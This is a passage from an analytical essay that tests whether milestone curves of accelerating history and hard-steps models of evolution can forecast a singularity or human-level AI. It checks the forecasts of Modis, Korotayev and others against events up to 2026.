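*Information in the Biosphere* (Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp, 2016) instead compares the information stored in human DNA with the information stored digitally. DNA has four possible letters, so each letter holds two bits and four letters hold one byte. A person's two sets of chromosomes contain about 6.2 billion letters, so one full genome from each of the 7.2 billion people then alive comes to roughly 10¹⁹ bytes. The world's digital storage in 2014 held about 5 × 10²¹ bytes, roughly 500 times as much.

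All the DNA in all the cells on earth holds much more information, about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp estimated that digital storage would match it in about 110 years if it kept growing at its recent pace. That figure is correct for growth of 38% a year, the top of their range, but at 30% it would take 135 years.

However, nearly all of this DNA consists of copies. Every cell in a person's body carries almost the same DNA, and any two people's DNA is about 99.9% identical. If we count only one genome per species, with ten million species and a billion letters each, the total is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Digital storage in 2014 was already two million times larger, though it is also full of copies. So digital information either overtook genetic information long ago or will do so in the next century, depending on whether copies of DNA count.

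Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp think digital information could bring about a transition comparable to the origin of DNA or language, because computers copy it accurately, recombine it freely and increasingly act on it through AI. Those are good reasons to take the comparison seriously, but they don't depend on how much digital information exists. A large archive of security footage holds far more bytes than a human genome but, unlike the genome, has no instructions for building an organism.

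### From organisms to machines

If the rise in life's complexity is mainly passive, it supports only a weak forecast. As long as lineages keep multiplying and changing, one will probably become more complex than any before it, but it needn't descend from the most complex lineage today. McShea made this point about primates in 1994. If something pushes primates in general towards intelligence, we can expect our descendants to be more intelligent than we are. But if primates have only spread away from a lower limit, a species near the top, such as ours, is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

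Machines change differently, because engineers choose which designs to keep and build the next ones from those. Computers easily pass the ancestor–descendant test for a driven trend, since a new processor is nearly always faster than the one it replaces. The minimum has hardly risen, because factories still make very simple chips for toasters and greeting cards, but a driven trend doesn't require a rising minimum. So even if Gould is right about life, that gives us no reason to expect machines to stop improving.

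For the same reason, forecasters can't use billions of years of evolution as evidence that machines will keep improving. Further improvement depends on whether people keep paying for better machines and engineers keep finding ways to build them. A driven trend can also end. The rise in limb types among aquatic arthropods was probably driven, since for a while even the simplest species gained new types. The rise stopped hundreds of millions of years ago, although the number of species kept growing.

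## Are the milestone curves an effect of how the lists are made?

Biologists can apply one rule for counting cell types or limbs to every animal, but nobody has such a rule for milestones. A curve drawn through milestones may therefore reflect how people chose them more than it reflects history. If people list recent events one by one and lump remote ones together, milestones will seem to become more frequent towards the present even if the world changed at a steady pace.

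### Even steps on a logarithmic timeline

In *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blogger argues that the milestone curves are an effect of how the lists are made. The blogger imagines someone in 1600, who would have named as many great events from the previous century as we would from the twentieth. Today's list makers reduce the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but give separate entries to radio, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the internet.

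List makers also want to cover a very long period and still mention some things their readers remember. On an ordinary timeline ten metres long, starting at the origin of life, all of recorded history would fit into about the last hundredth of a millimetre. A logarithmic timeline solves this problem by giving the period from 1,000 to 100 years ago as much space as the period from 100 to 10 years ago.

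Suppose a list maker scatters events evenly along such a timeline. Each event is then older than the next by the same factor, r. If one event happened T years ago, the next happened T/r years ago, and the gap between them is

T − T/r = T(1 − 1/r)

If events happened 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, each is 10 times as old as the next, so r is 10. The gaps are 900 and 90 years, each nine-tenths of the earlier event's age. Gaps in Kurzweil's charts are also proportional to age, which makes the milestone rate a constant divided by the age, a hyperbola. The blogger gets this curve without assuming anything about evolution or technology.

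The blogger also fitted a straight line to Modis's gaps and ages on ordinary axes and got an R² of 0.7. This is weak support, because the few oldest gaps, which last billions of years, affect the fit more than all the others.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, suspects that his own list has the same fault. He dates the main events of the past 40,000 years by counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Farming comes 128 lifetimes before 2040, writing 64, Greek democracy 32, and so on down to the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. He then asks whether the pattern only reflects how people remember the past. Perhaps individual memories and history books give equal space to each interval, although each is twice as long as the next. He adds that he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the end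 point, which may have led him to notice the patterns that suited him.

### How much of the fit comes from the spacing

Some arithmetic on Modis's dates, which is not a result he published, shows how far this explanation goes. Without the Big Bang, the list has 27 milestones, from 10 billion years to 5 years before 2000. The ages fall by a factor of two billion in 26 steps, or by a factor of about 2.3 per step. If the steps were perfectly even, the milestone rate would be

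1/gap = r/(r − 1) × 1/T ≈ 1.8/T

Korotayev's fitted constant is 2.054. Counting the ages back from 2029, as he does, raises the constant expected from even spacing to 1.9. Uneven steps raise it slightly more, which leaves little for a law of evolution to explain.

The constant mostly reflects how detailed the list is:

| Milestones per factor of ten in age | Rate if evenly spaced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1/T |
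| 2 | 1.5/T |
| 3 | 1.9/T |
| 5 | 2.7/T |
| 10 | 4.9/T |

Modis's list has about 2.8 milestones per factor of ten in time. Schmidhuber's list, in which the time left halves at every step, gives exactly 2/T. If Modis had kept ten milestones per factor of ten, the same history would have given about 5/T.

The date of the singularity follows in much the same way. Modis's gaps shrink by a factor of about 2.1 on average, and the last one, from the transistor to the internet, is 45 years. At that pace, the remaining gaps would add up to 45/(2.1 − 1), or about 40 years, which would put the singularity around 2035. Any list of this kind that extends to the present will usually give a singularity within a few decades.

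### A gap measured against itself

Korotayev's R² of 0.999 can't show whether the curve is an effect of how the list was made, because the charts compare each gap with an age that includes it. A milestone's age is the gap to the next milestone plus the next milestone's age. The gap therefore can't be longer than the age, so an event 100 years old has a gap of at most 100 years, and only much older events can have gaps of hundreds of millions of years.

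This doesn't guarantee a good fit for every list. If someone listed one event every 400 million years, all the gaps would be equal and there would be no correlation. But such a list would have no entries from the past 300 million years, except perhaps one for today, and nobody makes lists like that. Once a list has entries of every age, the fit is nearly certain to be good. If 27 dates fell at random on a logarithmic timeline as long as Modis's, R² would typically be about 0.97.

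His real dates do better than chance because they are so regular. In 25 of the 26 steps, the age falls by a factor between 1.5 and 4. With random dates, about 15 steps would be outside that range.

Modis's method helps explain the regularity. He pooled 302 dates from thirteen lists and sorted them into logarithmic time buckets, which get longer towards the past. He says he chose these buckets so that each would catch one cluster of dates, and each cluster became one milestone. He based this on clusters he had seen when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales. But merging all the dates in a bucket removes most of the short gaps between dates, which makes the spacing more even.

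In one of his sources, Modis noticed the same habit that the blogger describes. Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar compresses the history of the universe into a single year, with months for the early events and seconds for the latest. Modis thought that in places Sagan was filling one calendar slot after another, as if the format rather than the events determined the spacing.

The older entries in the finished list are coarse. A single milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, the arrival of plants on land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. Those events took more than 200 million years, about as long as the period covered by the next 22 milestones. Another milestone is almost entirely about the first orangutan. Modis's method treats these two milestones as equally important, which is hard to believe unless closeness to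 humans counts as importance.

### Different sources, similar curves

The musician and computer scientist Jaron Lanier had raised a blunter form of the objection after hearing Kurzweil speak. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit. A pessimist, he wrote, could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the recent failed Mars missions, in that order, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He also remembered a curve from his childhood in which the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and the movements of the 1960s came faster and faster. The curve seemed to be heading for a singularity of moral progress around 1969, which didn't happen.

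Kurzweil's chart of fifteen lists and Modis's chart of milestones plot largely the same evidence. At least eleven of the fifteen lists are ones Modis had already collected, and two more are his own. The lists are still a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked the points himself, since other people made most of them.

Korotayev's stronger defence is that the lists Modis and Panov drew up independently match closely. Panov later added articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used, so Korotayev used Panov's earlier version for the comparison.

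The comparison of Modis's and Panov's lists rules out copying and makes it unlikely that the curve comes from one man's tastes, but it can't rule out a bias they share. Both men looked back from about the year 2000, so both may have included too many recent events, even if they used different sources.

It is also less surprising that the constants are similar. Panov's 20 entries, from 4 billion years ago to 1991, average about 2.2 per factor of ten in time. Even spacing at that rate would give a constant of about 1.5, or 1.6 counting back from 2027, while Korotayev found 1.886. This match is looser than the one for Modis, but Modis and Panov only had to make lists of roughly the same length to get similar constants. If Panov had listed a hundred revolutions, his constant would have been above 5.

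Their sources also had more in common than their bibliographies show. Nine of Panov's 27 Russian-language references were translations of Western works. Many of his revolutions are the beginnings of periods with standard names, such as the Mesozoic, the Neogene, the Upper Palaeolithic, the Neolithic and the Middle Ages, which scientists learn in both Moscow and Geneva. Scientists divide recent time more finely partly because more evidence survives from it, since old rocks erode or melt and wooden tools rot. Two careful authors could therefore produce the same curve even if neither was biased towards his own time.

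In a class survey in the University of Virginia's *Making Predictions*, people answered without a bibliography, and almost all the breakthroughs they named were recent. The lecturer warned that the date of the survey might have influenced the answers. Real acceleration would produce the same result, so the survey is only weak evidence of a bias toward recent events.

Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline can reflect a real pattern, though. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes a period after the Big Bang when cosmic evolution slowed down. Physicists also use a logarithmic timeline for the early universe, counting forwards from the beginning, for a physical reason. In the first minutes, the temperature fell to a tenth each time the universe became a hundred times older, so changes that needed a particular temperature came further and further apart.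 Defenders of the milestone curves would need a quantity like temperature that they could measure without first deciding which events were important.

### What Modis says about forgetting

Modis wrote in his 2012 chapter on the singularity that fading memory "by itself would suffice" to explain the pattern. He says he kept the passage despite the editor's vehement objections. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what the internet was.

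Modis now thinks the problem is smaller. His *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people don't forget the greatest events. He adds that the shape of his latest curve depends mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which is too short a time for anything so important to be forgotten.

But list makers can lump events together without forgetting any of them. In the 2002 list, the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas and the scientific method form one milestone, though they span more than 150 years. The last three milestones before 2000 are only about 50 years apart. Modis also argues that people recognised the importance of the internet and AI immediately, so he is unlikely to have missed a recent milestone. The greater danger is that he has included recent events that later historians will merge or drop.

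Schmidhuber's history of computing shows how much judgement goes into choosing milestones. He counts the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's programmable machine about two centuries later, the theory and first working computers of the 1930s and early 1940s, and the Web in 1990. Each interval is about half the one before. He leaves out the transistor because he considers faster switches predictable, incremental progress. Modis counts the transistor as part of one of the greatest milestones in the history of the universe, yet both lists produce an accelerating curve.

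For his newer list, Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates and added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. Several eminent scientists saw the list and suggested only one or two additions each. He takes this as tacit approval, but people shown a finished list are unlikely to question its spacing. ChatGPT was trained on human writing, so its milestones probably reflect whatever habits human list makers have.

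### Extending the chart to the present

Kurzweil's first "Countdown to Singularity" chart stopped about thirty years before he published it. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil about the prospects for AI, extended the line to the previous month. The extended line put major inventions about a week apart. Drum asked why, in that case, the Singularity was still 40 years away.

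Drum could have got any interval, not just a week, by choosing how close to the present to draw the line. When the gap is a fixed fraction of an event's age, a month-old event has a gap of a week or two, and an event from yesterday has a gap of several hours.

Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that this one only showed that change had accelerated in the past. He is right that the line can't be extended into the future, because the axis measures years before the present. But Drum had extended it only over thirty years that had already happened, and if the line described history, it should have held for those years too. Drum's objection doesn't apply to Korotayev's formula, because the formula counts back from 2029 and gives one milestone every twelve years for 2005.

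Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, drew a broader conclusion from Drum's chart in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have shown a singularity then. Kelly thinks people would have seen the same thing when cities appeared or when radio was new. He calls the singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back at exponential growth.

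Like Kurzweil, Kelly mistakes the hyperbola for an exponential. His conclusion still holds for Kurzweil's chart, but for a simpler reason. The horizontal axis counts years before the present, so whenever the chart is drawn, the line heads towards a gap of zero between milestones at that date.

Korotayev's method estimates the date instead of assuming it, so it doesn't have this fault. If Franklin had known Modis's dates up to the industrial revolution, he could have extrapolated the shrinking gaps to about the middle of the twenty-first century, not to 1800. This result is less impressive than it looks, because Modis chose those dates around 2000. Franklin would have made his own list, and probably filled it with events from his own century.

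In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same at every point, but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, growth from 10 million to 20 million looked the same on the graph but had far greater effects.

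Kurzweil's reply to Kelly is a good one, but it relies on knowing what a network of 10 million nodes can do. The milestone charts don't contain that information, so they can't identify a threshold for AI, and Kurzweil in effect gives up using them to forecast one.

Kelly has since narrowed his claim. When he republished the essay in 2026, a reader objected that a phase transition, in which the rules of a system suddenly change, needn't show up as a special point on a growth curve. Kelly admitted that he had confused the two, and said that such a transition could come "any day now".

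### Lists that could settle the question

Lists made in earlier centuries could show whether the acceleration is real or comes from a habit of list makers. Cutting a modern list short, as in the Franklin example, can't show this, because a modern author chose the early entries too. If the acceleration is real and leads to a date in the 2020s or 2030s, a list from 1750 should have fairly long gaps even near its end, and a curve fitted to it should give a date centuries later. If the habit produces the curve, the fitted date should fall soon after 1750.

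Schmidhuber illustrates how such a test might turn out with an imaginary historian in 1525, who could have noted Western printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would converge in 1540. However, Schmidhuber picked the three events to make his point.

One genuine old list gives a different result. The English monk Bede, writing in 703, divided history before Christ into five ages of 1,656, 292, 942, 473 and 589 years. A sixth age began with Christ and was still going on when Bede wrote. The ages don't shrink steadily, and the latest turning point was already 700 years old. Bede took his scheme from scripture and wasn't looking for the most important events, so his list is little evidence of Modis's habits. But it shows that people who divide up the past don't always place more divisions near the present,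 and that the test needs many lists of different kinds.

The other approach is to fix a rule before looking at the dates. For instance, researchers could count the first appearance of every major animal body plan. According to Panov's list, all the modern ones, including vertebrates, appeared within a few tens of millions of years around the Cambrian explosion. A list made by this rule would therefore show a burst more than 500 million years ago and no milestones since. A rule about tools or writing would produce no milestones until humans existed, and then a rising number. Researchers would still have to allow for lost evidence, but they couldn't add a milestone just because a period looked empty.

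History could have accelerated even if the milestone curves fail the test. The blogger thinks population growth may have driven most of the speed-up in the past two thousand years, with about two breakthroughs per century for every billion people. Until the 1970s, world population followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2026, so a constant rate of breakthroughs per person would have produced the recent part of the milestone curve. Population estimates also don't depend on anyone's choice of events. The blogger leaves open how much of the pattern comes from population and how much from the list makers. Population can't explain any of the pattern in the billions of years before people existed.

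## What can be learned from transitions that had to happen for us to exist?

Even a list of milestones chosen by a perfectly fair rule would cover only one planet, and that planet had to produce intelligent beings for the list to exist. Suppose simple life arises on 10¹⁵ planets, and one in a trillion of them goes on to produce intelligent beings. Historians on each of those thousand planets would find an unbroken record of progress from cells to animals to brains to themselves. They would find the same record if every planet with life produced intelligence, so they can't use it to determine whether their planet was typical or extremely lucky.

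Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect. It is a particular problem for forecasters because our existence required every earlier transition to succeed but doesn't require the next one to. A run of past successes may therefore be no guide to whether the next one will succeed.

### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to work out how lucky we were from the date of our arrival. Humans appeared about 4.6 billion years after the Earth formed, and Carter took the Sun's stable lifetime to be about 10 billion years. The two times are within a factor of about two of each other, although nuclear reactions determine one and evolution the other. He considered three possibilities for the average time evolution would take to produce intelligence if nothing ever cut it short:

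- If it is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth.
- If it is about the same, two unrelated processes happen to take equally long, which is unlikely.
- If it is much longer, most planets never produce intelligence. The few that do must manage it before their star makes them uninhabitable, and they will probably manage it fairly late.

Carter thought the last possibility explained our date best, and concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

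*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) checks the premise that unrelated timescales seldom coincide. In a list of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38 fall between a tenth of a year and ten years. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far more than the age of the universe, so few could fall in any narrow band. The check supports Carter's argument only if the possible timescales for evolution are spread about as widely, and nobody knows whether they are.

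### Why hard steps come out evenly spaced

Carter pictured the route to intelligence as a series of steps. A hard step is one that would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. His candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and a late breakthrough in the development of the brain.

Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, illustrated the model with a lockpicker who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly every attempt fails. In his example of an attempt that succeeds, the times are roughly 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but nobody could tell from the other three times which lock usually takes one hour and which takes a hundred.

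The mathematics is short. Suppose step i has a small constant chance λᵢ of happening in any year once the step before it is complete. Within a period much shorter than 1/λᵢ, it is about equally likely to happen in any year. The probability density for n steps happening in order at times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is then approximately

λ₁λ₂…λₙ

The times don't appear in this expression, so every possible set of times is equally likely. The chance that all the steps finish by time T is λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!. Dividing the density by this chance restricts attention to the lucky planets and leaves n!/Tⁿ, from which the λs have disappeared as well. The completion times therefore behave like n points thrown at random onto a line of length T. On average such points divide the line into n + 1 equal parts, so the expected time of the kth step is

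kT/(n + 1)

If a planet completes four hard steps within 5 billion years, the expected times of the steps are 1, 2, 3 and 4 billion years, leaving 1 billion years at the end. Making the second step a million times less probable would make successful planets a million times rarer, but the expected times on those planets would stay the same. *New Hard Steps Results* reports that the mathematician David Aldous extended the result to histories that can branch, with several processes competing at each fork.

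The milestone lists don't fit this pattern, because their gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Twenty-two of Modis's milestones fall in roughly the last 210 million years. If they had all been hard steps, they would be scattered over most of the Earth's history, so most of them must have been fairly easy once the earlier ones had happened. This kind of selection therefore doesn't explain the acceleration, and we can't tell from the acceleration which steps needed luck.

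The time left after the last step also averages T/(n + 1), so it roughly indicates how many hard steps there were. Carter expected the Earth to remain habitable for another 5 billion years, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models reduced this to about 1 billion years, so he raised the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

Life began perhaps 400 million years after the Earth became habitable, but under the model this early start does not show that life starts easily. In the example with four steps, the first step comes at least that early on 28% of successful planets, even if life almost never starts. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) likewise warns against treating the early date as a measurement of how easily life begins.

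### How improbable the steps might be

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses the dates of these transitions to estimate how long each would usually take. In its main example, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and will stay habitable for another billion years. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence roughly now.

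They assumed very little about the average waiting time for each transition, giving equal probability to every factor of ten from about five minutes, the time of a very rapid bacterial division, to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated on the dates of the transitions, correcting for the fact that nobody could observe a history in which a transition came too late.

The table shows how probable they find it that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of producing intelligence in time.

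| Transitions included | Chance above 1%, before using the dates | Chance above 1%, after | Chance above one in a trillion, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 5.9% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The dates are strong evidence against very short waiting times, because a transition that usually takes a million years is very unlikely to take a billion. But we can't use them to tell a waiting time of a hundred billion years from one a million times longer, because observers would see similar histories in both cases. The most extreme figures in the table therefore come largely from the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit is arbitrary.

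A weaker conclusion holds even with a much lower limit. If no transition in the middle row can have an average waiting time above 40 billion years, there is still only a 10% probability that intelligence had more than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in time. This assumes that each transition was equally likely at any time during the period when it was possible.

Finding a second, independent origin of life would rule out the longest waiting times for life to begin. By the same reasoning, multicellular life can't be astronomically improbable, because it seems to have arisen more than 40 times. Red dwarfs are small stars that last about a trillion years. If their planets were as hospitable as Earth, the model implies that the extra time would make them between ten thousand and ten billion times more likely to produce intelligence, and we should expect to find ourselves on one. Because we don't,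 Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes these planets hostile to complex life, which astronomers may be able to check.

### Oxygen instead of luck

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025) suggests that there may have been no hard steps at all. Carter had found it hard to think of a reason why intelligence should arrive late if it evolves easily. Geologists can offer a possible reason, which is that the air had too little oxygen for intelligent life during most of the Earth's history.

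People can live permanently only where the air has at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The air has reliably had that much for about the last 400 million years, the final 9% of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need far less, but probably more than the air contained during the first half of the Earth's history. On this account, each transition may have needed little luck once conditions allowed it.

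Mills and colleagues also question whether a transition that seems to have happened only once was improbable. Other instances may have died out without a trace. Biologists long thought that only one lineage of complex cells had ever made a captured photosynthetic bacterium a permanent part of itself, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have known about them. The first lineage to make a transition can also prevent others from making it. For example, the earliest bacteria to release oxygen may have outcompeted any rivals that were still evolving the ability.

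Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He grants that environmental conditions could have determined when each known transition happened, but thinks this leaves two facts unexplained. The first is that we see no civilisation spreading through space. He infers that something on the way from dead matter to such a civilisation must be very improbable, and that if it wasn't any of the steps so far, it must lie ahead of us or in the planet's starting conditions. The second is that the gaps between major transitions are similar to one another and to the time the Earth has left, which he would consider a remarkable coincidence if none of the transitions were improbable.

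His point about the gaps is weaker than it looks. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The longest gap between them is only two to three times the shortest. But hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. By the formula above, the longest of four gaps in a single history would be at most three times the shortest only about one time in ten. The candidates are more evenly spaced than hard steps usually would be. This may be partly because people chose them, and some authors used even spacing as a criterion.

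The account by Mills and colleagues has a gap, because it depends on oxygen having risen for reasons that didn't require luck. They think the rise was probably only a matter of time once photosynthesis existed, but they also say that nobody knows whether the Earth's pace was typical, and that an improbable rise would itself be a hard step. They don't claim to have refuted Carter. Telescopes could help decide between the two accounts, since oxygen-rich air should be common on old Earth-like planets if Mills and colleagues are right.

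### If evolution did it, can engineers?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Moravec compares this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that Moravec's argument assumes that intelligence evolved without extraordinary luck. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Its inhabitants could still make the argument and correctly conclude that intelligence is possible, but they would be wrong to infer that it is easy to find.

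The same problem affects plans to copy evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though their own inputs put the low end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶, and a century of growth at the recent pace would have brought that to about 10³¹. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but nobody knows how much. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, they might also have to repeat the simulation about a trillion times.

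We can learn more from developments that weren't necessary for us to exist. Bats use echolocation, for instance, but humans could have evolved without it. If someone initially thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding it here should make them consider 100% a hundred times as likely as 1%.

Intelligence also evolved separately in distantly related animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and elephants also seem to rival apes in some respects. This repeated evolution, which biologists call convergent, suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly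 clever animal doesn't take extraordinary luck.

The first and last parts of the route remain uncertain. The shared ancestor already had neurons, and may have had some other feature that made brains unusually easy to extend. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins that the ancestor already had. No second species on Earth has reached human-level intelligence, which might mean that the last part is very hard, or only that the first species to get there prevents others from doing so.

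### How to count our own existence

These arguments assume that our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up and find that your room is one of the first ten.

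The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random member of whichever group exists. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for the larger group. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, and seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

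Self-sampling among intelligent beings gives the result at the start of this section when applied to planets. All intelligent beings find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, however rarely that happens, so their finding is no evidence of how often it happens. Self-indication favours hypotheses on which there are more observers like us. If intelligence appears on every planet with life instead of one in a trillion, there are up to a trillion times as many such observers, so self-indication favours the first hypothesis by up to that factor. Under self-indication, then, selection effects do little to weaken Moravec's argument.

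But self-indication is hard to accept, because it can overwhelm almost any other evidence. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. Since we see no civilisations in space, self-indication also favours the view that intelligence is common but can't spread. Shulman and Bostrom report Katja Grace's argument that this counts against AI capable of travelling between the stars, but they think the possibility that we live in a computer simulation may cancel the effect.

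Daniel Whitmire also rejects Carter's treatment of our existence, at least for the origin of life. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises his case. Scientists often test a theory against known facts by asking how probable those facts would have been beforehand if the theory were true. If life is hard to start, life on Earth would have been improbable beforehand, so Whitmire counts its existence as evidence that life starts easily. This would be right if we had picked out the Earth before knowing what was on it. But we are bound to find ourselves on a planet with life, and with enough planets, at least one will have life even if life is very hard to start. Whitmire's argument therefore still requires choosing between the two assumptions.

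### Timing and speed of takeoff

We can't use the long gaps between the steps that led to humans to predict a date for AI. The gaps depend mainly on how long the Earth stays habitable if Carter is right, or on oxygen if Mills and colleagues are right. Neither affects how quickly engineers improve machines. Hanson expects the next great step, a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, to take much less than a million years if it happens at all, but he can't infer this from the spacing of the earlier steps.

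The hard-steps model limits how much luck our evolution could plausibly have required. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as the Earth. With twenty steps, the figure is about 1%. Evolution is therefore unlikely to have needed hundreds of separate lucky events, which makes human-level AI look more feasible but doesn't indicate when it will arrive.

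How hard a step was for evolution is also a poor guide to how hard it will be for engineers. Yudkowsky cites the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times because half a wheel is useless to an animal. An engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it. Yudkowsky adds that even if a hard step made animals like mice extremely rare in the universe, engineers could still study the mice we have.

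For takeoff speed, the important question is whether observer selection hides a hard step late in the evolution of humans. Such a step would undermine Yudkowsky's argument from the fossil record that intelligence doesn't get steeply harder to improve. He thinks one is unlikely because early hominids became modern humans so quickly. In the example with four steps in 5 billion years, only 0.5% of successful planets complete a given hard step in less than 6 million years, roughly the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. About 4% complete it in less than 50 million years, his figure for the evolution of humans from mouse-like ancestors.

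These percentages depend on when the step first became possible. If only hominids could have taken it, 6 million years is the right figure. But if language could have evolved in any fairly clever animal during the past 300 million years, the right figure is 300 million, and 22% of successful planets would show a wait this short. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat language and intelligence as a single transition that was possible from 1.2 billion years ago. Shulman and Bostrom similarly allow for one hard step since the split from chimpanzees, though not for several. So human evolution could still contain one large stroke of luck at the very end, where it would most weaken Yudkowsky's argument.

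Yudkowsky suggests that if many different self-improving systems got stuck at the same point below the general intelligence of a mouse, it would be a sign that engineers had run into a hard step from earlier in evolution. The first system to get past it might then improve quickly. He has little confidence in this advice. It is also difficult to apply to machines that can write computer programs but can't find food in a field, because they don't fit anywhere on a scale from lizard to mouse to human. And since the scale stops at humans, it doesn't show how hard the next improvement would be.

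## How the forecasts compare with events up to 2026

Von Foerster forecast that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, but it was still finite when that date passed. That forecast was easy to check because people agree on what counts as a person. The other dated forecasts are harder to check because they concern milestones, which nobody has a rule for counting, or human-level AI, which forecasters define in different ways.

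### Counting milestones since 2000

Korotayev's formula for Modis's list, 2.054/(2029 − t), gives a rate, so adding the rate up over time gives an expected number of milestones. From the start of 2000 to the start of 2026 it comes to

2.054 × ln(29/3) ≈ 4.7

About 0.9 of these fall in the 2000s, 1.5 in the 2010s and 2.3 in the next six years. However, Korotayev fitted the formula to the gaps between milestones, and counting gap by gap gives a lower total. Modis's last milestone before 2000 was in 1995, 34 years before 2029. The next gap is 34/2.054, or about 17 years, and later gaps shrink in proportion to the time left.

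| Curve | Milestones due after 1995 | Number due by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Korotayev's formula, gap by gap | about 2012, 2020, 2024, 2027 | three or four |
| Modis's exponential fit | about 2008, 2015, 2018, 2019, 2020 and so on | no limit |
| Modis's logistic fit | 2033, 2078 and so on | none |

Korotayev doesn't believe the literal count, because he expects a slowdown. He published the analysis again in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025). He gives no date by which the slowdown must be visible, so events up to 2026 could not have refuted his forecast.

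By Modis's own assessment, his exponential fit has failed. In an update dated 2020, he noted that it required milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, wrote that "we have seen none", and concluded that there was no need for a singularity. His original article had pointed out that the fit placed all future milestones within less than 26 years, so that people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that could ever happen.

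The logistic fit did better, but it was also wrong. It predicted no milestone until 2033, or 2038 by the date Modis first published, but he now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023.

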